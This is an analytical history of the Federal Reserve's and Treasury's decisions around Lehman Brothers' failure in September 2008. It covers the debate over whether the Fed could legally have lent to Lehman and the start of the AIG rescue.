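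On 20 July Patrick Parkinson, deputy director of research at the Fed's Board, sent Bernanke and others a step-by-step account of how Lehman might fail. JPMorgan was Lehman's clearing bank, as it had been Bear's, and ran the same risk during each working day. If JPMorgan feared one morning that the overnight lenders would not renew their loans, it might refuse to return their cash. The lenders would be left with about $200 billion of securities, which they would presumably sell at once, and investors might then pull back from other dealers too. Parkinson thought the Fed could offer to lend to Lehman through the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF), but some of the collateral was not eligible. Even a $200 billion loan would not ensure Lehman's survival without a buyer, because news of the borrowing could lead others to demand cash.

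### The August information dilemma

On 8 August Parkinson circulated a "gameplan" for Lehman's failure. Officials would identify which of Lehman's activities could harm markets if bankruptcy suddenly ended them, gather information to judge how serious the harm would be, and look for ways to limit it. They settled on two main dangers, tri-party repo and derivatives that firms trade privately rather than on an exchange. They knew much less about the derivatives. Investment banks published the number of these contracts and their estimated value, but not their terms or the counterparties, so officials could not tell whom Lehman would owe, how much or when.

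Only Lehman and its counterparties could supply those facts, and asking for them was risky. Parkinson proposed forming a group of senior executives from the main trading firms to plan for a large dealer's default, without suggesting concern about any one firm. Steven Shafran, an adviser to Paulson at the Treasury, replied that this would have made sense in a calmer market, but that forming the group now could signal worries and make matters worse. Parkinson answered that "without gathering more info we will not come up with a sensible gameplan".

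On 15 August a New York Fed official reported that colleagues had met Lehman to ask about derivatives, that the meeting had "caused a stir", and that they had had to assure the firm they were not singling it out. Officials were then very reluctant to ask for Lehman's master agreements, the framework contracts that would have shown who its derivatives counterparties were, because they feared the request would send a "huge negative signal". One of them thought the industry group would be "less provocative" but warned that it could still "spook the market".

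In August, the need for secrecy limited what officials could find out, because anyone who heard their questions could guess why they were asking. Paulson eventually agreed that they needed the data, provided they collected it with as little disruption as possible. On 5 September, four weeks after the gameplan, Parkinson was drafting a letter asking Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, for it. Lehman filed for bankruptcy ten days later.

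The risk of asking depended partly on how unusual the request was. In March the New York Fed had put monitors into all four investment banks at once, and Judge finds no sign that the extra scrutiny stigmatised any of them. If officials had asked all four for lists of counterparties that spring, as a routine condition of access to the PDCF, the market would have learned little about Lehman. Their caution was reasonable by August, but they had missed the chance to ask more safely in the spring.

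### The repo book and the press, 9 to 11 September

On Tuesday 9 September, Korea Development Bank ended talks about investing in Lehman, and Lehman's shares fell 45 percent. That morning Meg McConnell, Geithner's adviser, sent Fed officials a summary of the firm's obligations. Lehman had more than 1.3 million derivatives deals. It had borrowed $182 billion in tri-party repo, 80 percent of it from ten lenders, compared with $50 billion to $80 billion at Bear Stearns. Geithner called Bernanke about the figures at nine that evening.

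The size of the repo book should not have surprised Bernanke, because Parkinson's July email had put it at about $200 billion. A New York Fed summary for the first week of September put it at about $150 billion, and a list drawn up on the following Sunday put it at $94.8 billion. Balances changed daily, and lenders were leaving by the end, which may explain some of the difference between these figures. The comparison with Bear seems to have been new on 9 September. Officials had had the July figure for seven weeks but apparently had not asked what it implied for a rescue like Bear's in March.

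At five that afternoon Paulson, Bernanke, Geithner and Cox held a call about a possible Lehman bankruptcy. Twenty minutes later Jim Wilkinson, Paulson's chief of staff, wrote that he "can't stomach us bailing out lehman" and that it would be "horrible in the press". Others still expected a rescue, and on Thursday a White House economic adviser told a Treasury official to "get ready for the Lehman bailout". The emails show that some staff disliked the idea of a bailout and feared the headlines, but do not prove that these concerns determined the decision. The commission listed political reaction among the reasons, along with the lack of a buyer, uncertainty about Lehman's losses and a mistaken belief that markets had prepared for its failure.

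It also listed moral hazard, the tendency of firms and their lenders to take more risk when they expect a rescue. On Wednesday Patricia Mosser, a senior vice president at the New York Fed, had set out three options for Dudley: find a buyer at any price, wind Lehman down, or force it into bankruptcy. She wanted no more Maiden Lanes and wrote that bankruptcy would be a "mess on every level, but fixes the moral hazard problem".

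### "Not one penny"

That Wednesday, New York Fed staff drafted a plan for the coming weekend. The Fed would summon the heads of the big banks with at most two hours' notice, to reduce the risk of leaks. Paulson would tell them that they had until Asian markets opened to agree on a way to recapitalise Lehman for an orderly winding down. He would also say that the government was willing to let it fail. The New York Fed would decide beforehand the most it was prepared to finance, but "not divulge our willingness to do so to the consortium". The staff suggested that any Fed support might last from two months to a year.

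Baxter confirmed to Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, that officials' public refusal to provide government money was a bargaining strategy. In 1998 the New York Fed had brought together the creditors of Long-Term Capital Management, a failing hedge fund, and fourteen firms had put in $3.6 billion of their own money. Officials wanted the banks to have that rescue in mind rather than the rescue of Bear Stearns. Geithner told Valukas that the New York Fed would have considered financing, but only for a willing buyer.

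Over five days officials gave different listeners different impressions.

| Date | From and to | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | New York Fed staff, among themselves | Set a limit on Fed financing and keep it from the banks |
| 11 September | Geithner to Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) | Government assistance was possible |
| 12 September | Paulson to Alistair Darling, Britain's finance minister | The New York Fed might give Barclays "regulatory assistance" |
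| 12 September, evening | Paulson to the bank chiefs | "Not one penny will come from the Government" |
| 14 September, morning | Wilkinson to a JPMorgan executive | The government was "united behind no money" |
| 14 September, morning | A Treasury spokeswoman to a reporter, off the record | Existing tools such as the PDCF should be used as needed |

The strategy achieved its immediate aim, because the banks agreed to pay, but it also made officials' intentions harder to judge. Cox told Valukas that most of the bank chiefs probably took Paulson's statement as a negotiating position and "were generally surprised when in fact there was no money there". Even Geithner was unsure. As Judge notes, he later wrote that when Paulson repeated the statement on a call on Thursday night, "I began to worry that he actually meant it". The government's main negotiators went into the weekend without having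 agreed on whether they were bluffing.

### The weekend

Paulson, Geithner and Cox met the bank chiefs at the New York Fed on Friday evening, 12 September. Bernanke stayed in Washington in case the Board had to vote on an emergency loan. The officials gave the banks the jobs of financing the assets that a buyer of Lehman would not want and preparing for Lehman's bankruptcy in case no sale took place. AIG had told the New York Fed that day that it might run out of cash within five to ten days. When Citigroup's chief executive asked whether they would also discuss AIG, Geithner replied, "Let's focus on Lehman."

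Bank of America, one of two possible buyers, had examined Lehman's books and decided that Lehman's assets were overvalued. Late on Friday its chief executive, Ken Lewis, told Paulson that he would buy Lehman only if the government took on about $65 billion of the assets. Paulson refused, and Lewis withdrew. The next morning John Thain, who ran Merrill Lynch and whose staff were helping to value Lehman's assets, concluded that Lehman would fail and that Merrill would be next. He called Lewis, and by Sunday Bank of America had agreed to buy Merrill instead.

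That left Barclays, a British bank, which wanted everything except a portfolio of property assets with a face value of $40 billion. Lehman carried the assets at $33 billion, but the bankers who examined them over the weekend valued them at $25 billion. Despite this gap, and some resentment at financing a bargain for a competitor, the banks agreed to lend against assets that Barclays did not want. Baxter put the amount at about $30 billion, Paulson told Valukas it was at least $20 billion, and the commission's chronology, citing interviews with Baxter and Lehman's president, Bart McDade, gives about $50 billion. The banks never finalized the terms.

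Barclays' deal to buy Lehman failed over a guarantee of Lehman's obligations. A merger takes weeks or months to close, and during that time the target's counterparties will keep trading only if someone promises to honour its obligations even if the sale falls through. JPMorgan had made that promise for Bear Stearns. Barclays needed a shareholder vote to make it for Lehman unless the FSA waived the requirement, and the FSA said there was no precedent for a waiver.

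The New York Fed would not give the guarantee in Barclays' place. Baxter argued that it could lend only against collateral, a legal claim that others dispute. He also argued that a public guarantee would have given everyone the wrong incentives. Barclays would gain if Lehman's condition improved, while taxpayers would pay if it worsened. Lehman's shareholders, protected by the guarantee, might vote against the merger and keep the firm independent.

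The FSA and the New York Fed later blamed each other for the late discovery. The FSA said it first heard of the guarantee on Saturday evening, when Barclays told it what the New York Fed was asking for. Baxter said the New York Fed did not learn that the guarantee was a problem until Sunday, and was "stunned", because Barclays had known all along that it would have to match JPMorgan's promise. Barclays could have expected the demand, since the Bear terms were public. But Geithner had spoken to the FSA's chairman on Thursday and could easily have asked about shareholder approval then, which would have given both governments three more days.

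Paulson appealed to Darling, who refused. Darling later said that he could not let British taxpayers in effect underwrite an American bank, and that he had wondered why no American bank wanted such a good deal. Paulson's public position that no government money was available may also have hurt the chances of a deal. According to an account by the journalist William Cohan in the commission's file, the FSA wanted some limit on Barclays' losses and refused partly because there was no American assistance. Darling and the FSA had heard privately that help was possible, but the offer was vague and contradicted what Paulson was telling everyone else.

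### The bankruptcy filing

On Sunday afternoon the Fed widened the range of collateral dealers could pledge at the PDCF. Lehman's executives thought the change had saved them. They went back to the New York Fed, where Baxter told them the parent company could not use the wider terms and had to file for bankruptcy. Only the American brokerage subsidiary could borrow, and only against securities it had already held at its clearing bank on Friday. The purpose was to let it close down its positions in an orderly way.

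The SEC and the Fed seem to have given Lehman opposite advice. According to the *Valukas Report Excerpt* (2010), Fuld recalled that an SEC division head called that afternoon and asked him to promise that Lehman would not file. Soon afterwards McDade called from the New York Fed to say that "the Fed has just mandated that we file for bankruptcy". Another Lehman executive remembered officials saying that they wanted the filing that night because of another event "which we can't tell you" about, a reference to the sale of Merrill.

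Officials were careful to leave the formal decision to file for bankruptcy to Lehman's board. When Cox and Baxter telephoned the board that evening, the directors asked twice whether the government was ordering them to file. The two officials conferred, said the decision was the board's, and added that the government had already made its position clear. Lehman's parent company filed at about 1.30 on Monday morning, listing $639 billion of assets. The Fed lent Lehman's brokerage subsidiary $28 billion that day.

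### What the officials had missed

Lehman moved its spare cash to New York each day and then sent money back to its London brokerage, which depended entirely on that money. Baxter told Valukas that the New York Fed did not know this until the parent filed for bankruptcy. Its monitors had been watching Lehman's cash for six months. When money stopped arriving from New York, the London business went into administration, the British form of insolvency, and its customers could not access their positions. The FSA had asked whether the New York Fed would lend to the London firm as it was lending to the American one, and was told it would not.

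The Fed had also looked for danger mainly among the large banks. A summary circulated on 11 September put large financial institutions' current exposure to Lehman at about $3 billion and their potential exposure at about $11 billion, amounts they could bear. Some of the worst damage came through lenders outside that group. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, lost money on Lehman's commercial paper. Investors then pulled out of such funds, and industrial companies that relied on them for short-term borrowing struggled to sell their debt.

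By Paulson's account, Bernanke told him on the morning of 12 September that they could only hope the market had had time to prepare. Several Fed policymakers were still calm the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy. James Bullard, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, said that Lehman's fate was among the large uncertainties that had now gone away, and that this was "normally" good for the economy. Bernanke later said that the consequences were worse than almost anybody had expected.

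### Judge's case for using loans to obtain information

Judge thinks much of this ignorance was avoidable. Judge reasons that in a modern market, a healthy firm with good collateral can usually borrow from someone. If a cash shortage persists after a central bank has lent heavily, lenders probably lack information about who will bear the losses, or rightly suspect that borrowers have too little capital. More loans will then ease the shortage while the underlying problem gets worse. But the shortage also makes the central bank's credit more valuable, so it can demand information in return. The Fed could have used what it learned to press firms to raise capital, to reassure lenders, and to ask Congress for new powers. It could have required Lehman to sell assets and raise capital to keep its access to the PDCF, and collected data on other firms' exposures so that it could publish them if Lehman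 failed.

The June stress test complicates this argument. The Fed used its position as a lender to get information from Lehman and discovered a $15 billion shortfall, but little action followed. Judge concedes that information does not guarantee action, but argues that officials would act sooner if they expected Congress and the public to hold them accountable for what they had failed to find out. That is possible, but officials in 2008 already expected to be blamed if Lehman collapsed.

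Judge's case is much stronger on the value of Lehman's assets. The Fed never checked the firm's figures that summer, but a group of competing bankers found an $8 billion gap in one portfolio in a single weekend. The Fed could have hired outside experts to do the same in June, as it had hired the investment firm BlackRock to assess Bear's assets in March. It also failed to notice Repo 105, a set of transactions that Lehman used at the end of each quarter to make its debts look smaller.

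The August emails show that Parkinson and others tried to learn about other firms' exposures to Lehman, and that fear of alarming the market slowed them down. Judge therefore goes too far in writing that there is "little indication" the Fed tried to do this. Judge's remedy would have worked best if the Fed had set its conditions for every dealer when it opened the PDCF. In a policy call on 10 March, Geithner had said that the Fed could not use access to an earlier lending programme to restrain the risks investment banks took.

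Enforcing such conditions on Lehman would have been even harder. Dudley had told Bernanke and Geithner in June that without the PDCF Lehman might already have suffered a full-blown liquidity crisis. Threatening to shut Lehman out for refusing to sell assets would therefore have meant threatening to start a run, and Fuld had good reason to doubt that the Fed would follow through.

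## The dispute over whether the Fed could have lent to Lehman

After the Barclays deal collapsed on Sunday 14 September, a Fed loan could still have bought Lehman some time. Since October 2008, Fed officials have maintained that the law did not allow such a loan. Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, spent four years studying the evidence, much of it documents that Valukas and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had gathered. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016), he concludes that the Fed could have lent legally and with little risk, and that legal concerns did not stop it from lending.

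### The officials' case

The Fed could lend only against security, and Bernanke says Lehman had far too little collateral to borrow what it needed. Baxter told the commission that without a buyer to guarantee Lehman's debts, the Fed would have had to guarantee them itself. He said this "naked" guarantee, unlimited in amount and without collateral, could not count as "secured to the satisfaction" of a Reserve Bank. Ball agrees that such a guarantee would not have qualified, but denies that Lehman needed one to open on Monday.

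The officials also doubted that a secured loan would work. In a 2015 memoir, Bernanke recalls asking Geithner that Sunday whether the Fed could keep Lehman in business by lending against the broadest possible collateral. Geithner said they would be "lending into an unstoppable run". The quickest creditors would use the Fed's money to get out at the expense of the rest, Lehman would fail anyway, and the Fed would be left with Lehman's bad assets. Baxter called such a loan "a bridge to nowhere", because Lehman's managers had already spent months looking for a solution.

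Part of this argument holds regardless of what the collateral was worth, because a loan replaces cash that has left the firm but does not oblige anyone to trade with the firm again.

### Two explanations in two weeks

On 23 September, Bernanke (2008) told the Senate Banking Committee that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" to Lehman. He said that its troubles had been well known for some time and that officials had judged that investors had had time to take precautions. He did not mention collateral or the law. In a speech on 7 October (Federal Reserve, 2008), he said that neither the Fed nor the Treasury had the authority to save the firm. He said that a Fed loan needed enough security to give "reasonable assurance" of full repayment, which Lehman could not provide. In 2010 he told the commission that saving Lehman would have required breaking the law.

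If the September account is true, officials had a choice and misjudged how well prepared the markets were, and Congress could fairly hold them responsible. If the October account is true, they had no choice, and the fault lay with laws that gave nobody the power to rescue an investment bank or wind it down. It would also mean that the reason the Fed's chairman gave a Senate committee for not rescuing Lehman was not the real one.

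Bernanke accepts this. The Independent's *Bernanke* reports that he admitted being less than straightforward because he thought revealing the limits of the Fed's power would worsen the panic. In his memoir, he adds that he and Paulson had agreed in advance to be vague. Paulson gives the same reason for his early statements and says he feared Morgan Stanley would fail within days.

The dates partly support this explanation. On 23 September the Treasury still had no general fund for failing firms. By 7 October Congress had approved $700 billion, so Bernanke could admit that he had been unable to save Lehman without suggesting that the next firm could not be saved either. But the need to calm markets does not explain what officials said in private. According to Ball, three Reserve Bank presidents praised the decision to let Lehman fail at the Fed's closed policy meeting on 16 September. American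 Banker's *Fed Officials Found Crisis Tools Lacking, 2008 Record Shows* reports that Bernanke told colleagues just after the bankruptcy that the best answer to moral hazard was to settle the terms of intervention before a crisis. The presidents had not been in the negotiations and may have misunderstood them. Scott Alvarez, the Board's general counsel, is a better witness. In 2010, long after the panic, he told the commission's staff that officials had thought the market "had an opportunity to shield itself", which is close to Bernanke's first account.

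### Ball's calculation

Lehman reported assets of about $600 billion and debts of $572 billion at the end of August, which left $28 billion of capital. The valuations of about $60 billion of the assets, mostly property and private equity, were doubtful. Barclays, Bank of America and the group of banks at the New York Fed all examined these assets, and Ball concludes from their estimates that Lehman had overvalued them by $15 billion to $30 billion. Its true capital was therefore between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion, close to the line between solvent and insolvent.

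Ball's main point is that a firm can be slightly insolvent and still have plenty of collateral. In a run, a firm needs cash only for debts whose holders can demand payment. Lehman had $115 billion of unsecured debt that was not due for at least a year, and those lenders could not run. The collateral is sufficient if

assets > debts − long-term debt,

which is the same as saying that capital plus long-term debt is greater than zero. Taking the full $30 billion off Lehman's assets gives $570 billion. If every creditor who could demand cash did so at once, Lehman would have had to find $572 billion − $115 billion = $457 billion. Its assets would have exceeded the largest loan it could need by $113 billion, or about 25 percent. Even if the doubtful assets were worth nothing, a surplus of more than $70 billion would have remained.

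Ball then estimates what Lehman would have needed for four weeks and what it could have pledged to the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF).

| Cash needed | $bn | Collateral the PDCF accepted | $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repo loans not renewed | 66 | Mortgages and mortgage securities | 55.0 |
| Extra collateral for derivatives | 9 | Corporate bonds and loans | 41.7 |
| Other commitments | 8 | Listed shares | 26.0 |
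| Unsecured debt falling due | 6 | Money market instruments | 4.6 |
| Less cash in hand | −1 | Municipal bonds | 3.5 |
| Total | 88 | Total | about 131 |

Lehman could have covered most of the largest item, the loss of repo funding, by borrowing from the Fed. When a repo lender left, Lehman would have gotten its securities back and could have pledged them to the Fed. When the Fed lent to Lehman's New York brokerage that week, it applied a discount of 16.7 percent to all collateral except Treasury and government agency securities. At that discount, $131 billion of collateral would have supported a loan of $109 billion.

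Ball calls some of these figures educated guesses. He assumes that JPMorgan keeps clearing Lehman's trades, that lenders keep accepting Treasury securities, and that Lehman's own banks keep all of the roughly $29 billion in deposits they held in May. The $131 billion also rests on Lehman's own valuations. If all $30 billion of overvaluation were in that pool, $101 billion would remain. That is more than an $88 billion loan, but after the Fed's discount Lehman could have borrowed only $84 billion against it. This is a harsh assumption, because some of the doubtful assets were outside the pool. Still, the margin is thinner than the table's totals suggest, and a worse run would have required the Board to approve a new loan against Lehman's other assets.

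### The missing collateral analysis

Phil Angelides, the commission's chairman, had read months of emails about a possible rescue and found no one who said the law forbade it. At the hearing on 1 September 2010, he called the outcome "a conscious policy decision not to rescue the entity", as HousingWire's *Crisis panel chair* reports. At the hearing where Baxter testified, the vice chairman, Bill Thomas, complained that officials had made many of their decisions "behind closed doors" and that the available details did not explain those decisions to the public.

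Bernanke testified the next day that he had relied on work by the New York Fed, whose staff had been analysing Lehman around the clock. The commission wrote to ask for the analysis, the names of the people who did it and the size of the shortfall in dollars. Bernanke answered that New York Fed officials had given him the information by phone, and he supplied no figure for the shortfall. Asked about the shortfall too, Baxter replied that as far as he knew the Fed had never seriously considered a bridge loan to the parent company. That makes it unlikely that the staff spent the weekend measuring the collateral for one. Alvarez told Angelides that nobody had written a report on the collateral because "There was no time for that".

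According to Ball, Baxter is the only Fed official who gave a figure for how much Lehman needed. At the hearing he suggested $40 billion on top of the roughly $60 billion that the Fed had provided to the brokerage through all its programmes. Six weeks later he wrote that saving the whole firm would have taken an amount "vastly greater" than $60 billion.

The New York Fed did have its stress tests from the spring and summer, which Bernanke cited. Ball reads them as evidence that the Fed could have lent. In the harshest test, Lehman lost $88 billion of repo funding (by coincidence the same figure as Ball's estimate of the loan) and ended up $67 billion short of cash. The securities that the repo lenders returned would have been worth more than the shortfall, even if it was the $84 billion that Judge reports.

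Alvarez told the commission's staff that the people in the building had heard bidders complain about the hole in Lehman's accounts and Lehman's executives ask how they could open on Monday, and "understood" that there was not enough to lend against. This is a believable account of how tired people reach a conclusion, but the bidders were talking about solvency, which was a different question from whether the collateral would cover a loan.

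### The Friday criterion

Only the New York brokerage could borrow from the PDCF, so on Sunday afternoon Lehman's staff planned to collect securities from the parent and another subsidiary and pledge them through the brokerage. The rule that became known as the Friday criterion prevented this by limiting the brokerage to securities it had held on Friday. Alex Kirk, a Lehman executive at the meeting, said officials told them that each company would now be "a box in and of itself".

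The restriction also cut off the London brokerage's cash. The parent had guaranteed the brokerage's debts, so it would default if the brokerage did.

Baxter defended the rule in a letter to the commission. If the parent had moved securities to the brokerage and then gone bankrupt, its creditors might have asked the court to take them back, and the Fed would have lost part of its collateral. He mentioned two legal grounds for such a request. A preference is a payment of an old debt that favours one creditor over others shortly before a bankruptcy. A fraudulent conveyance is a transfer meant to cheat creditors or made for less than fair value. Ball doubts that either applied, because the parent would not have been paying an old debt and the brokerage would have owed it for the securities. He also finds the defence circular, since the rule helped cause the bankruptcy that Baxter was guarding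 against.

That second objection holds only if a loan would have kept the parent out of bankruptcy. A lender who expected Lehman to fail within the week, with or without help, had good reason to worry about a bankruptcy court. Baxter's defence therefore explains why officials who had already decided that Lehman could not be saved would be cautious, but it does not justify that decision.

The law did not prevent the Fed from lending in London either. On 21 September the Board opened similar credit to the London brokerages of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch, and nine days later Morgan Stanley's London brokerage was borrowing $25.5 billion.

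Lehman's executives believed that the Fed had also barred them from using the wider range of collateral it had announced on Sunday. Baxter denied this and pointed to a New York Fed letter dated 14 September, which was emailed at 2.24 the next morning, after Lehman had filed for bankruptcy. Even Dudley misstated the terms at the policy meeting on 16 September, but the brokerage was already borrowing against the wider range, including some securities that Lehman's own staff had called "very toxic".

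### Who decided

Although section 13(3) left the decision to the Fed, Ball argues that Paulson made it and that the Fed's leaders deferred to him.

Much of the evidence comes from the participants. Geithner recalls Paulson saying on the Thursday call that he did not want to be known as "Mr. Bailout". Paulson ran the negotiations in New York and told Geithner "It's over" after Britain's finance minister refused to help. The White House chief of staff had told Paulson that the president approved a wind-down without federal money, and that Paulson should come back before agreeing to anything else. Ball finds no record of a conversation between Paulson and Bernanke from Friday's breakfast until five o'clock on Sunday, when the decision had already been made. The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin describes Paulson telling Geithner and Cox that Lehman had to file immediately, partly because Paulson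 did not want the firm to use the wider lending terms.

Ball suggests that the Fed's leaders wanted the Treasury to protect them politically when they made unpopular decisions. He also thinks personality mattered, because people who knew both men describe Paulson as forceful and Bernanke as deferential.

Bernanke and Geithner both write that the decision was legally the Fed's. Paulson says he would have accepted Fed financing if it had secured a buyer. Only Sorkin, who relied on anonymous sources, writes that Paulson excluded Lehman from the wider lending terms. Geithner had his own reason for refusing, which he gave Bernanke that Sunday. Paulson clearly led, but that does not mean the Fed would have lent if he had stayed in Washington.

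His role affected what others could check afterwards. Bernanke testified that he was ready to call the Board together if a loan would help. He never did, so no minutes record the governors' reasons for refusing. Alvarez's lawyers wrote a memo for each section 13(3) loan the Board approved, but they wrote none for a Lehman loan.

### Replies to Ball

The economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz responded in Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*. They doubt that Lehman was solvent, that officials had authority to lend to it if it was insolvent, and that a loan would have done much to limit the crisis.

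On solvency, they point out that Lehman had opened its books to possible investors around the world and that none except Barclays would buy. They also cite a 2013 estimate by William Cline and Joseph Gagnon that Lehman's debts exceeded its assets by $100 billion to $200 billion. Ball replies that Cline and Gagnon based their estimate on the firm's condition after its bankruptcy, which had itself destroyed a great deal of value. By March 2014 the bankruptcy estate had $304 billion of accepted claims and only $86 billion to pay them. Counterparties had closed out derivatives on terms that may have cost Lehman $50 billion to $75 billion, and the hurried sale of the brokerage may have cost about $40 billion more. These losses would still leave at least $100 billion of the gap without a clear explanation, and Ball concedes that this is one of the murkiest parts of the story.

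Even so, a $100 billion hole on 14 September is hard to believe. Barclays and Bank of America were looking for reasons to pay less, and the other banks were about to finance the worst assets, so all of them had an interest in finding losses. They found about $30 billion at most, but they worked in a hurry, and the group at the New York Fed had not yet examined the derivatives.

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz say they lack the expertise to judge the strict legal question of the Fed's authority, but they object on principle. When a central bank lends to an insolvent firm against collateral, short-term creditors are repaid and the central bank takes a claim ahead of the bondholders. In a democracy, they argue, elected officials should make that choice. Ball's own arithmetic supports this objection, because the loan is safe for the Fed only if the holders of the $115 billion of long-term debt rank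 behind it and absorb any loss. But Congress did not make solvency a condition of such loans until 2010. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, the 2018 book that grew out of his monograph, Ball says Congress should correct that change.

They also warn that if a central bank lends to insolvent firms, borrowing from it becomes a sign of insolvency and healthy firms stay away. That did not happen in September 2008. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley borrowed heavily from the same facility the Fed was using to lend to the brokerage of a bankrupt group, although in a panic they may have had little choice.

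Their last argument is the hardest to answer. At the end of July 2008, a market-based measure of the capital American financial firms would lack in a severe downturn exceeded $900 billion, and Lehman was not among the ten largest contributors to that shortfall. Even if the Fed had saved Lehman, other firms would soon have needed help. They conclude in Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis* (2018) that whether Lehman was bankrupt or only nearly so is "largely beside the point". Ball thinks that even a slow winding down would have done less damage than a sudden bankruptcy, which seems right about the direct losses, such as those of the Reserve Primary Fund. But the money that recapitalised the banks came from Congress, which at first voted the rescue fund down even after Lehman had failed. Ball himself allows that Congress might never have created the $700 billion fund if Lehman had survived,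 and nobody can say how the autumn would have gone in that case.

### Secret facts and the meaning of "satisfactory"

In September 2008 outsiders could not have tested the official account, because the make-up of Lehman's collateral, the bidders' estimates and the Friday criterion were secret. So was the fact that the Fed had no written analysis of the collateral. Ball's calculation depends on documents that only the later investigations made public. The dispute over these matters has narrowed a good deal, mostly in Ball's favour, because no Fed official has published competing figures.

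More documents would not settle what counts as satisfactory security. No court has interpreted the phrase, and the only public formal interpretation by the Board's lawyers is in an October 2008 memo on a programme to buy companies' short-term debt. (The Fed refused Ball's request for the memos on Bear Stearns and AIG.) The lawyers wrote that a Reserve Bank's discretion was "extremely broad", and that it could even accept collateral worth less than the loan. Alvarez later summarised the test as "You have to be pretty confident you will be repaid." The lawyers were justifying a programme the Fed wanted, so they had reason to read the law generously. But they were the same lawyers, writing within weeks of Lehman's failure, and the Fed had just lent to AIG against collateral that Ball considers harder to value than Lehman's.

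If a loan's legality depends on officials' confidence that it will be repaid, the New York Fed could lawfully have either made or refused an $88 billion loan against $131 billion of collateral. Bernanke's claim that a rescue would have broken the law holds for an unlimited guarantee or for a loan that officials expected to lose money on. For a loan of limited size, it would be more accurate to say that the Fed judged the risk too great.

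### Whether a valuation could have settled the matter

A valuation that weekend could not have established whether Lehman was solvent. Estimates of how much its assets were overvalued ranged from $15 billion to $30 billion, and its reported capital was $28 billion. The estimates were also changing. Barclays first put the overvaluation at $7.5 billion, then raised it to between $23 billion and $27 billion by 13 September. The New York Times reported in 2014 that a New York Fed team had made a preliminary finding that Lehman was solvent, but that senior officials did not know about the finding.

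It was easier to judge whether the collateral would cover a loan. The margin was wide enough that a rough estimate would have been enough, and the staff could have started with the June stress test and Lehman's list of assets.

Even a careful estimate would not have answered Geithner's objection, because the value of the collateral depended partly on what the Fed did. Some of the securities that the brokerage pledged that week were backed largely by Lehman's own credit, so they were worth much more if Lehman survived. Lehman's derivatives and half-finished property projects also lost value once it filed for bankruptcy. Officials could therefore reasonably have used higher or lower values depending on whether they expected the loan to stop the run.

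## AIG, the loan, the payments to its counterparties and what was withheld

On 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), another firm that it did not supervise. AIG consisted of more than 200 companies operating in over 130 countries and had $830 billion in assets, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Status of Government Assistance Provided to AIG*. GAO's later audit, *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011), is the fullest account of the rescue. It draws on officials' emails and on interviews with officials, AIG and the firms to which AIG owed money.

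### Credit default swaps and collateral calls

Two businesses outside ordinary insurance drained AIG's cash. One was its unregulated subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps on collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a security backed by a pool of mortgage securities, loans and other debts. Swap buyers paid AIG a regular fee, and AIG guaranteed that they would get back the CDO's face value, or par.

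A default might be years away, if it came at all, but most of the contracts also required AIG to hand over collateral when a CDO's market value fell. Suppose a bank holds a CDO with a face value of $1 billion, fully covered by AIG. If the CDO's value falls to $900 million, AIG must give the bank $100 million in cash. If the value falls to $600 million, AIG must raise the total to $400 million. AIG gets the cash back if the price recovers, but it must hand the money over when the price falls, even though nobody has defaulted.

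The amount due depends on a valuation, and by 2008 these CDOs hardly traded. If AIG thinks the CDO is still worth $800 million, it will offer only $200 million, and the bank has no market price to prove it wrong. In the autumn of 2008 AIG and its counterparties were $4.3 billion apart on CDOs with a face value of about $71 billion. A downgrade of AIG's own credit rating would also bring further demands for collateral, just when other lenders were least willing to help.

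The other business lent out securities that belonged mainly to AIG's life insurance companies. Borrowers left cash as collateral, and AIG invested much of it in mortgage securities. Only about 20 percent of the collateral was still in cash, so AIG would struggle to repay borrowers if many of them returned the securities. The programme reached about $94 billion at its peak.

### What the supervisors and the New York Fed knew

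AIG's supervisors had noticed both problems by late 2007 but did not connect them. In November, the lead state regulator for AIG's life insurers told the Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised the parent company, that losses in the securities lending business had reached about $1 billion. The Office was worried that AIG Financial Products' valuations of CDOs might not match market prices. According to the state regulator, the Office did not tell it about this concern. GAO found no sign that either supervisor spoke to the Fed about AIG before the summer of 2008, so the New York Fed followed the company through public information.

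On 29 July AIG's chief executive asked Geithner whether AIG could borrow from the Fed in a crisis. The chief executive says he described the firm's cash problems, and that Geithner thought giving AIG access to Fed loans would probably cause the crisis AIG feared.

New York Fed staff first met the Office of Thrift Supervision about AIG on 11 August. Three days later one of them reported that the Office was generally comfortable with AIG's liquidity. A New York Fed summary of the same date described AIG as "under increasing capital and liquidity pressure" and apparently in need of substantial long-term funds. Both documents are in the *Chronology of Selected Events Related to Lehman Brothers*. The Office had legal access to AIG's books and was less worried than the New York Fed, which relied mostly on published accounts and analysts' reports.

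By 2 September New York Fed staff considered AIG's liquidity "precarious". They suggested in a note that AIG could use the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF) to close its positions in an orderly way, but questioned whether it needed such help to survive. A week later AIG's chief executive returned to ask Geithner about becoming a primary dealer, which would have given AIG access to the PDCF. He says he never received an answer. Geithner told GAO that he did not recall hearing evidence of an acute, impending crisis at their meetings.

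On Friday 12 September, AIG told the New York Fed that it had five to ten days of cash left. A downgrade early the next week would bring $10 billion of collateral calls and require another $3 billion in cash. Some banks were already refusing to lend to AIG even against securities. The New York Fed's notes also record a $2.7 trillion derivatives book, $1 trillion of it with 12 large counterparties. These figures are the face value of the contracts, far more than AIG could lose on them, but they showed how many large firms would have to replace or settle contracts if AIG failed.

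Geithner later testified that this was the first time the Fed had received non-public information pointing to "potentially fatal" liquidity problems. He may be right about the scale of the problem, but the note of 2 September shows that his staff had recognised the danger ten days earlier. They had no figure for the cash AIG would need, and AIG had no reliable one. Estimates rose from $20-40 billion on Friday to $35-124 billion on Sunday. The highest estimate was for a case in which nearly all AIG's short-term funding came due in one week.

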